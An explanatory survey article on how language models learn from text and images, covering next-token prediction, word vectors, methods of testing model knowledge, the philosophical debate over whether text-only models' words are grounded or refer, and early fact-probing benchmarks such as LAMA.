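# What language models learn about the world from text, and what images add

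## How language models learn from text and how their knowledge is tested

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given stretch of text. The large ones, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to do this from a substantial part of the internet and many books. They also learned a lot besides grammar. Even a model trained only on text, without any images, will usually answer that Paris is the capital of France and that ripe bananas are yellow.

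Researchers in machine learning, linguistics, psychology and philosophy study where such answers come from, how far to trust them, and what a model gains from images in addition to text. Their work covers two kinds of model. A text-only model has no images, sound or action in its training data. A vision-language model takes both images and text, and developers usually build one by extending a text-only model.

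### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the next steps in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The network encodes each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and uses these vectors to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numerical weights on its connections) to make the right token slightly more probable in that context and the others slightly less. For a large model, this process repeats over hundreds of billions of words.

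In the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, and it melted," the word after "it" should be a verb, probably in the past tense. If 2,000 English verbs would fit, a model that knows only grammar might give each a probability of 1/2,000. The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so this model's penalty is −ln(1/2,000), or about 7.6. A model that gives "melted" a probability of 0.6 has a penalty of about 0.5. To reduce the penalty that much, the model's parameters have to encode some link between ice cream, sun and melting. The model learns this link by trying to predict the word, so nobody has to label the sentence as a lesson about heat.

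A model can close the gap more easily by memorising the phrase. Models do memorise some text, but this helps little with the next sentence, about gelato on a dashboard, and most sentences of any length are new. Training favours regularities that cover many sentences because they lower the penalty on all of them. But training only pushes a model to match what people write, so where writing differs from the world, a well-trained model matches the writing.

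### From contexts to word vectors

Linguists had a version of this idea long before there were computers to try it on. The distributional hypothesis, which Coelho Mollo and Millière trace to Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth (1957), holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The oldest way to put it to work is to count. Here are some invented counts of how often three words appear near four others in a small collection of text:

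| | drink | cup | bark | leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 40 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | 50 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 6 | 1 | 35 | 25 |

Each row is already a vector. Researchers commonly compare two rows using the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is more than 0.99 for tea and coffee, close to the maximum of 1, and 0.14 for tea and dog. Tea's row is much more similar to coffee's than to dog's, even though nothing in the table records that tea is a hot liquid.

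The method is known to give some words with opposite meanings similar vectors. "Hot" and "cold", for example, often appear near the same words, such as "weather", "water" and "drinks", so their vectors are close together. Similar use is therefore good evidence that two words are related in meaning, but weaker evidence that they mean the same thing.

Modern models start from arbitrary vectors and adjust them to predict tokens better, rather than keeping a table of counts. Words that occur in similar contexts still end up with similar vectors, because they call for similar predictions. The models also compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". Researchers call any such vector, at any layer of the network, a representation. Philosophers dispute whether a representation built entirely from other words is about tea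 or only about the word "tea", a question known as grounding.

### Adding images to a language model

Most vision-language models in the research literature have three parts. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns a picture into a set of vectors that describe its regions. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors to the size and kind that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then receives the converted vectors along with the words of a question and predicts the next token, as it does with text alone. If a training example pairs a photograph of a red bus with the question "What colour is the bus?", training raises the probability of "red".

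Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, retrained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many studies use, with the original data and settings. In the first of two stages, only the projector learns, while the image encoder and the language model stay frozen, so this stage cannot change how the model handles pure text. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, the projector and the language model both learn from questions and instructions about images, which can change how the model handles text. Some developers argue for keeping the language model frozen throughout to avoid harming its performance on text.

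OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. It learns from captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption nearby vectors, and it doesn't generate text. Other models learn from text and images together from the start, so they aren't built from a text-only model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus is one of them, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*.

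### How researchers test for knowledge

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, and no one can look up a fact such as "ice cream melts" among them. Researchers have to infer what the model has learned, either from its output or from its representations.

The simplest way to test what a model has learned is to compare probabilities across a pair of sentences that differ in one fact. For example, a researcher can measure the probability a model gives to "melted" after "She left the ice cream in the sun, and it", then replace "sun" with "freezer" and measure it again. If the model has learned that ice cream melts in the sun but not in a freezer, the probability should be higher after "sun". Scoring the same final word in both contexts is safer than scoring the two whole sentences, because a sentence can score higher merely by containing more common words. A careful test also includes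 an ending such as "stayed hard", which should be more probable after "freezer".

Sentence pairs work even on a model that has not learned to follow instructions. However, they measure what is likely in writing, so a model may give a common false claim a higher probability than an unfamiliar true one. A model that gives the correct sentence a higher probability may still not use that fact when answering a question.

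Researchers also test models by asking them questions. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) asked a set of models questions of the form "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" For each question, they asked four more in which a wrong category, such as "vehicle" or "fruit", replaced the right one. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and a model earned credit only if it got all five questions right. This strict scoring is useful because a model that always answers "Yes" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 1 in 32.

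A model may answer a test question correctly because it saw the question during training. Qin and colleagues checked for this in a second test, for which they turned the pictures in an existing set of image questions into written descriptions. Their vision-language models might have trained on the original questions, so the researchers removed the descriptions and asked the questions alone. Most of the models did not do substantially better than chance, so memory of the answers could not explain their scores. Wrong answers are harder to interpret than right ones, because the model may lack the fact, misunderstand the phrasing, or tend to answer "Yes" whatever the question.

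#### Looking inside the model

A probe examines a model's internal representations rather than its answers. To test whether these representations distinguish animals that live in water from those that don't, a researcher collects the vectors the model computes for "salmon", "eagle" and a few hundred other animal names in ordinary sentences, labels each one "water" or "not water", and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does well on vectors from new sentences, the vectors seem to hold the information.

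High scores on new sentences may not be evidence about the model, because the same animal names turn up in them and a flexible classifier could have learned the list name by name. A probe therefore needs a control. The researcher tosses a coin for each animal, so that salmon and eagle might both become "heads", and trains the same classifier on these meaningless labels. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 88% on the coin tosses, the result mostly measures the classifier's capacity to memorise. If it scores 90% on the real labels and only 55% on the coin tosses, that would be evidence about the model. Testing the classifier on animals that were not in its training data is a further safeguard.

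Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information can be extracted from a model's representation. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to alter the representation and see whether the output changes.

Probes need labels, and they examine one property at a time. Representational similarity analysis compares whole systems, even if their vectors have different numbers of dimensions and no common axes. It measures how closely the systems agree on which items are similar. For example, a model's vectors might give cosines of 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for dog and bus, and 0.2 for cat and bus. People who rate the same pairs for similarity from 1 to 7 might give 6, 2 and 1. Both lists put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1.

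Qin and colleagues used the method to compare language models with each other and with WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy (dog, canine, mammal and so on). They drew 100 random samples of 100 concepts, and each sample yields 4,950 pairs to rank. A score over so many pairs is an average, and averages hide things. Most of a high correlation can come from coarse contrasts, such as animals against vehicles, while the two systems disagree about the details. One text-only model and its vision-language descendant scored 0.95 against each other in this study and still differed plainly on the test with written scene descriptions. (A related measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, looks only at each item's closest neighbours.)

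#### Comparing a model with its own descendant

That last comparison uses matched models, meaning a vision-language model and the text-only model it was built from, given the same test. For example, a researcher might ask both "Is a ripe banana yellow?" without showing a picture. The two share their original text training, so any difference in their answers must come from what the developers did afterwards. Qin and colleagues assembled seven such pairs, including LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna and Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5.

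When developers add images to a text-only model, they usually also train it on many captions, questions and answers, all of them text. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Flash Vision Exp, which it had built on its text-only V4 Flash of April. The newer model did better on all but one of seven text benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). The images may have helped, but so may four months of other improvements to the training, and the scores can't separate the two. A cleaner experiment would train another copy of the text-only model on the same captions, questions and answers without the images.

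### Which models still learn from text alone

Readers can no longer tell from the term "large language model" whether a system has seen images. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it both for language-only systems and for systems that also process images, depending on context. Text-only models are now a minority among the strongest models, but some remain.

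Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared the leading models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, with 337. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, with 323. Closed models had reached that level about six months before. Ergo reads and writes only text (TrustList, *Ergo launch*). Amazon (2026) presents it as a model for software engineering and office tasks, where the lack of vision matters less than it would elsewhere.

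Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, also accepts and produces only text, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2, which Willison had praised that June in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

The other large open-weight families have been adding image input. Moonshot's Kimi K2 handled only text, but K2.5 added vision in January 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). DeepSeek's V4 models also handled only text when they appeared in April, although many closed rivals already worked with images, audio and video (TechCrunch, *DeepSeek previews new AI model that ‘closes the gap’ with frontier models*). By September, DeepSeek had released a successor, V4.1 Flash, that processes images and text natively. Z.ai has since released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, that accepts images and video,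 the first in its series to do so according to TechNode.

A specification that lists text as a model's only input describes what the model accepts, which is good evidence but not proof of what it was trained on. A developer can train a text-only model on descriptions written by a vision-language model, and some of the text-only model's information about how things look would then come indirectly from images.

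The choice of models for research on what text alone can teach is therefore narrow. Most of the leading closed models are unsuitable, because many were trained on images and outsiders cannot inspect their representations. Ergo and GLM-5.3 can be inspected, but they are recent and very large. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes. The language models in the seven pairs that Qin and colleagues studied have only seven or eight billion parameters. Most of the published evidence comes from models of about that size, from the text models that vision-language models are built on, and from older systems such as GPT-3.

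If a small text-only model gets something right and the controls hold, then text was enough to teach it. A failure might come from the limits of text or from the model's small size, and the only way to tell is to test a larger text-only model.

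## What it means for words to be grounded, and whether text can do it

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He illustrated it with a learner that knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary to learn from. Every word it looks up is defined in more Chinese characters, which it must look up in turn. It might work out exactly which characters go with which, but it would never find out that one of them stands for horses.

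Harnad had in mind the AI of his day, whose programmers chose the symbols and wrote the rules for handling them. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks and cones. Winograd's code linked the word "block" to the simulated blocks, so whatever meaning the word had in the program came from him.

A language model has only the vectors it learned from text, with no hand-written links like these. The similarity between its vectors for "tea" and "coffee" reflects a relation between words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's question also applies to language models, and they call it the vector grounding problem. They ask whether a model's vectors are ever about dogs or rainstorms, or only about patterns in what people write.

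### Five meanings of "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different connections, and two people who disagree about whether a model is grounded may be talking about different ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate them, and a system can have one without another:

| Grounding | What it connects | A system that has it | What that system lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | A person who has only read about enriched uranium | Sensorimotor grounding: she has never seen or handled any |
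| Sensorimotor | A word and the perceptions and actions that go with it | The "S-model", an imaginary network that learns from recordings of everything people see, hear and do | Perhaps referential grounding, for reasons given below |
| Relational | A word and other words | The table of word counts for tea, coffee and dog | Communicative grounding: it can't settle with anyone what "tea" means |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | A phone assistant that asks whether a caller means Paris in France or Paris in Texas, then hands over to a clerk | Epistemic grounding: it has no store of facts about either city |
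| Epistemic | A word and entries in a store of knowledge | MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections using medical rules and facts | Sensorimotor grounding: it never perceived a patient |

Harnad's own solution was to tie symbols to sensorimotor representations of how objects look to a system's sensors and of the features that distinguish one category from another. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links representations to each other and doesn't explain how any of them is about anything. A picture dictionary would help a human learner only because her eyes already connect her with the things pictured.

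In one thought experiment, surgeons fit millions of people at birth with implants that record all their sensations and movements, and engineers train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of any recording. Its representation of "football" would be linked to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Yet the network would relate to its recordings much as a language model relates to its text, because it only predicts more of the same and never touches a ball. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system can have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could ask for and still lack referential grounding.

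They rule out relational grounding on its own for a different reason. The same pattern of relations can fit many sets of things. "Bigger than" orders a mouse, a dog and a horse in the same way as a pebble, a brick and a house. Text contains far more relations, which narrows the choice, but something else must still determine which set of things the words are about. Conversations and knowledge bases are also made of representations, so Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding as the kind that matters for Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts this step but argues that they have not solved the vector grounding problem.

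### The octopus

The best-known argument that text cannot supply meaning is that of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is natural language understanding). It runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or sounds.
2. A system that trains only on form gets no access to that relation.
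3. So such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it has.

Bender and Koller take the thing outside language to be a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. They define meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the speaker's wish that somebody open the window, and understanding the sentence means getting from e to i. A second relation pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays constant across contexts. They argue that a system trained on form alone can learn neither relation.

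In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and type messages to each other over a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It can manage small talk, where replies only have to be coherent. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it, the octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but it has seen how B responded to similar-looking messages. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which satisfies A. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice, and A would realize that it isn't B if the bear didn't attack first.

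The story's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. When Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out. Bender and Koller had reasoned that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. But a model that learns regularities doesn't need to memorise each reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch, and ask whether the messages mean anything even then.

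Two other tests in *Climbing towards NLU* are harder to get around. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model is trained on English text and photographs that aren't linked to the text, and then has to say how many dogs in a new photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests look unfair, but argue that the unfairness lies in what the training data leaves out. Likewise, the octopus could not pick out the coconut from a row of objects on a beach.

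### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue against the idea that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. People understand "justice" and "wit", which don't pick out any object, and "perpetual motion machine", which couldn't. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know the word without having considered all these cases. In each case, somebody pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered, and this shared role makes it a stamp. When credit cards arrived, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them, because a change in the concept of payment carries over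 to every concept connected with it.

Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters so that someone will deliver them already has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such roles because human concepts shaped the text, much as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity shaped those movements. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often places a protein's parts correctly around a zinc ion, though its training data included no zinc ions.

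These examples count heavily against the view that meaning is reference, but Bender and Koller hold a somewhat different view. They allow intents about bank accounts and purely hypothetical worlds, so a speaker can mean something by "perpetual motion machine" on their account too. To refute their first premise, Piantadosi and Hill need the stronger claim that relations among concepts can be enough for meaning without any connection to things outside them. That is plausible for some words. "And" means what it does because of how it combines with true and false statements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model could learn the full meaning of such words from text.

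With "coconut", though, Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus is missing part of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and compare the octopus with people who don't know that water is H₂O. So both sides agree that the octopus lacks something, but they disagree about whether what it has is a poorer kind of meaning or no meaning at all.

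### Whether words can inherit their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference and argue that text can carry it. If ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail doesn't refer to anyone. But suppose Luke, a logic student, reads that sentence in a short article and texts it to you. He has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano (Kurt Gödel proved the theorem), so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead.

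The explanation comes from externalism, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. Externalists hold that a word refers to something because of the history of its use in a community, even if an individual speaker doesn't know that history. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have said the same things about "water", but their words referred to different liquids because each community used the word for the liquid around it. Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they defer to people who can.

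A model trained on the sentence Luke read is in a similar position to him, because the characters it receives have a history that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants don't. They don't prove that it does, but they answer the objection that a speaker must intend to refer to Peano. If that means intending to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, Luke would be referring to Gödel, which he isn't.

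Their conclusion is only about whether the words a model produces refer. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and they do not claim that it can work out what its words refer to. The octopus's "coconut" could inherit its reference to coconuts from the castaways, even if the octopus could not find one on a beach. Their conclusion therefore does little to challenge Bender and Koller's point about learning.

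### What a learner could get from assertions

Bender and Koller noticed that unit tests could give a learner some information about meaning in their Java example. Unit tests are short checks such as "assert x == 3", and programmers usually write ones that will pass, so the tests reveal something about what the code does. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret them would already have partial grounding. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised this argument mathematically to study how much a system could learn about meaning from text if it learned perfectly.

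In their model, a language is a set of strings together with a value for each expression in each context. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. The learner may put questions to an oracle, a source that is never wrong. Each question asks whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions, the learner must convert an expression e into a representation μ(e). A separate procedure, δ, then compares two representations without asking the oracle anything more. The learner succeeds if, for every context in which both expressions are valid,

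⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1.

In other words, the representations must always reveal which expressions are equivalent.

The first theorem shows that a learner can work out from text which expressions have the same value if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and records that string's position in the list. The first match for both "2+6" and "3+5" is "8", so they get the same number. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the target expression itself.

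The second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can depend on context, as it does for variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues build a family of tiny languages out of Python programs. Each program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n is less than M, and then prints either leq() or True. The number n is written out in the program, but M is a hidden constant that differs between languages and may be infinite. To succeed, the learner has to know in which programs leq() has the same value as True.

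Suppose the learner asks about every n up to 1,000 and the oracle always answers that the two are equal. An infinite M would produce those answers, but so would M = 1,001, and these two languages disagree about every program from n = 1,001 upwards. Wherever the learner stops, some finite M fits all the answers so far and makes the learner wrong about later programs, so no learner can succeed on the whole family.

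The proof depends on strict assumptions. The learner must be right in every context, and it must not know M beforehand. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. Values in this model depend only on the surrounding text, whereas what "the dog" refers to depends on which dog is around. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about English, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

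The obstacle also probably has little to do with text itself. Someone who watched the Python programs run would see True or False for each n, which is the same information the oracle gives, and would be no better able to guess M. The theorem is at least as much about drawing general conclusions from finitely many examples as about form and meaning. The positive result for arithmetic is also limited, because a learner that succeeds has only sorted expressions into groups of equal value, which is relational grounding. Merrill and colleagues note that if meaning consists of identifying objects in the world, an ungrounded system clearly can't have it.

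### Whether feedback can supply reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some text-only models have referential grounding, and their argument concerns the models' internal states as well as their words. In their February 2026 version, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and was selected, through evolution or learning, for carrying it. Smoke carries information about fire but wasn't selected for that, so it doesn't represent fire. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because they did. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there. The selection requirement is meant to allow for such errors, since a state that could never misrepresent anything wouldn't represent anything either.

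A text-only model's link to the world is indirect, because it runs through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most people's link to enriched uranium is indirect too. Selection is the harder condition for a model to meet. A model that only learns to predict the next token is judged only by how well it predicts text. But chatbot developers usually train the model further on human feedback. People rank its answers by norms that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers then adjust the language model to score well. Because the truth of an answer depends on the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states that survive this training do so partly because they carry information about the world.

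A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, and researchers have found that these states affect its output. In a domain this constrained, prediction alone may be enough to produce states that represent the board.

It follows that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A text-only model with the right training can have it, while a model that takes images as input might represent only patterns of pixels if its training never selected for anything more.

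*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* identifies a weak point in the argument from feedback. Training rewards agreement with people's judgements, so the states that survive it track what people believe. If every rater thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the model would be rewarded for saying "Sydney". *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a related doubt about whether such training gives a model functions directed at particular things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation may often be wrong and still have its function, as when an animal bolts at every shadow. But real predators shaped the animal's alarm, whereas the model's answers are shaped by people's opinions about the world.

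This objection is much weaker when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that train on images, language and records of movement together. A robot that misjudges where a cup is will fail to pick it up. A text-only model can get this kind of feedback when a computer runs the code it writes. That might ground its representations of what programs do, but it would do little to ground its representations of physical things such as coconuts.

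### Intentions and borrowed meaning

The sceptics have also changed their argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, concede that a speaker can use a name without any contact with the person or thing it names. They argue instead that words have no meaning on a particular occasion unless somebody's intention settles what they mean, and that language models have no such intentions.

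Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they take her to mean that. Most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' reading was more natural. Pronouns also depend on the speaker's intention. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that seem unambiguous. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and different communities could use them under different conventions, so the speaker's intention has to settle which convention applies. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean part of a car.

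They allow one exception. If Sita overhears a sentence about a bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, the speaker's intention fixes the meaning of her report. This is close to the inheritance that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. It doesn't obviously help a model that writes a new sentence, because no earlier speaker meant anything by that sentence.

The claim that intentions fix which bat is in question is persuasive, but the claim that models have no intentions is more open to dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second claim partly by saying that training on text gives a model no information about the things words refer to, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny. A model also distinguishes the two bats internally, since it computes a different vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Piantadosi and Hill would say that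 an output arising from such a state has intent in one sense, because it expresses an internal representation of meaning. Whether this is enough to be an intention depends on what else an intention requires, such as a belief or a purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think their conclusion makes chatbots useless, because they hold that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from text that strictly speaking has no meaning.

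Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They diagram how a person with a question can arrive at claims about the world. The person can observe the world directly, for example by seeing that snow is white, read and interpret what other people have written, or prompt a model and interpret its output. On the last route, the model has no contact with the world. It works on content that people have already grounded, and a person turns its output back into claims.

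Floridi and colleagues count a model's answer as sound if it contains only claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable content. They count any other answer as a hallucination, even if it is true. This definition makes human content the standard, so it can't serve as independent evidence that a model's competence is only borrowed. Apart from the mathematics, their disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is quite narrow. Models and readers both connect to the world through other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is good enough for models because it is good enough for people who talk about uranium. Floridi and colleagues think people differ because they also have experience of their own, which models lack.

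*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, June 2026) proposes what this borrowed kind of reference would consist of. Rhee objects to picturing reference as a hook between one word and one thing, since nobody can inspect another person's mental hooks. We judge that people are talking about Paris by seeing that they can tell it from other places, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the subject later. A word's referential profile, in Rhee's term, is the whole structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings and uses through which it can converge on its object. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory. A model can have only what human practice has left in language, which training turns into relations among numbers, so Rhee calls its reference derivative.

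Unlike Coelho Mollo and Millière, Rhee holds that a model could acquire reference only through relational grounding. This view fits how language models work, and it gives researchers things to look for, such as internal features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge as an entity and not just to its name. It also makes reference easier to attain, because much of a profile is performance that others can observe. Someone who thinks the octopus's messages are empty could grant that it has a superb profile for "coconut" without changing their mind.

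### Which kind of grounding an experiment can test

In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to van Duijn and colleagues. They also report that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that the question is ultimately empirical. In her view, researchers should check whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

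Examining a language model's internals can't settle what its words refer to if they inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Consider one model trained on everything written on Earth before chemistry, and another trained on everything written on Twin Earth in the same period. The texts are the same, so with the same training settings the two models could have identical parameters. If externalists are right, "water" would still refer to H₂O in the first model's output and to XYZ in the second's. No probe could detect this difference, because the models themselves would be identical.

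Experiments test relational grounding more directly than other kinds. Sentence pairs, probes and representational similarity analysis all measure which words, properties and facts a model associates with each other. A text-only model has no sensorimotor grounding because it receives no sensory input, but researchers can test how much it has learned from text about things people learn through their senses, such as which colours look alike.

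Experiments can also test one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for referential grounding, that a model's internal states carry information about the world. In 2021 Bastien Liétard's team found that language models' representations of cities held some information about their coordinates, and that larger models did better than smaller ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats probing results as strong evidence that models' internal states carry information about the world. Carrying information isn't enough for grounding, though, and neither is matching the world's structure, since it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts this but concludes that text-only models may still represent the world, depending on how they use the match.

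Roma Patel and Pavlick came closer to testing use. They drew small grids out of text characters and showed models a few examples of how direction words such as "left" or "north" matched positions on the grid. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, extended the mapping to related words and to grids it had not seen, including rotated ones, while smaller models failed. A few examples were apparently enough for GPT-3 to apply a structure it had already learned from text to a new set of positions. One way to test for selection is to compare a model's states before and after feedback training, and to change those states to see whether its answers change with them. This could show that training strengthened a state that tracks a city's location because that state led to correct answers. Whether that amounts to reference would still depend on whether the two conditions are the right ones.

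## Facts that language models store as relations

Relational knowledge is knowledge that fits the pattern of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Computer scientists call this a triple. "Is a" relations between kinds, such as (spaniel, is a, dog), also fit the pattern, but they follow rules of inheritance that relations like "born in" and "capital of" do not.

Researchers can easily turn a triple into a test. They write one template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", then fill in the subject and leave the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model passes if its most probable word for the blank is "Florence". The same template works for every person in a database, so a few dozen templates can test tens of thousands of facts.

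### What BERT could fill in

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used such prompts to build LAMA, one of the first tests of the facts in language models. Its largest part has about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain, and covers 41 relations. The best model they tested was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned by guessing words hidden anywhere in a sentence, so it could use the text on both sides of a gap. Although nobody had trained it to answer questions, its larger version ranked the right word first, out of about 21,000 candidates, for 32.3% of the facts. A standard program for extracting facts from text scored 33.8%, but the researchers had given it sentences stating the facts and helped it match the names.

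But a program that knows nothing about the subjects can score 22.0% by answering every question about a relation with the object that occurs most often in the test. For example, it might answer "English" for every country's official language. For relations in which both sides can have many partners, such as which countries have diplomatic relations, BERT barely beat this baseline (24.3% against 22.0%). For one-to-one relations such as "capital of", few questions share an answer, and BERT scored 74.5% against the baseline's 1.8%. That is good evidence that BERT had learned particular facts, though the test has only 937 one-to-one facts.

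A language model can also guess a fact from a name. BERT's five best guesses for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were all Italian cities, and Florence, the correct answer, tied for first with Rome. Someone who had never heard of Conti could have produced the same list because his name sounds Italian. The 2021 review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* cites experiments in which BERT guessed answers from surface cues like this.

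A badly worded template can also make a model appear to know less than it does, which is why Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what the models knew. Other researchers then used software to search for better prompts. According to the review, such a search can tune the prompt to the most common answers, so that some of the knowledge credited to the model comes from the prompt.

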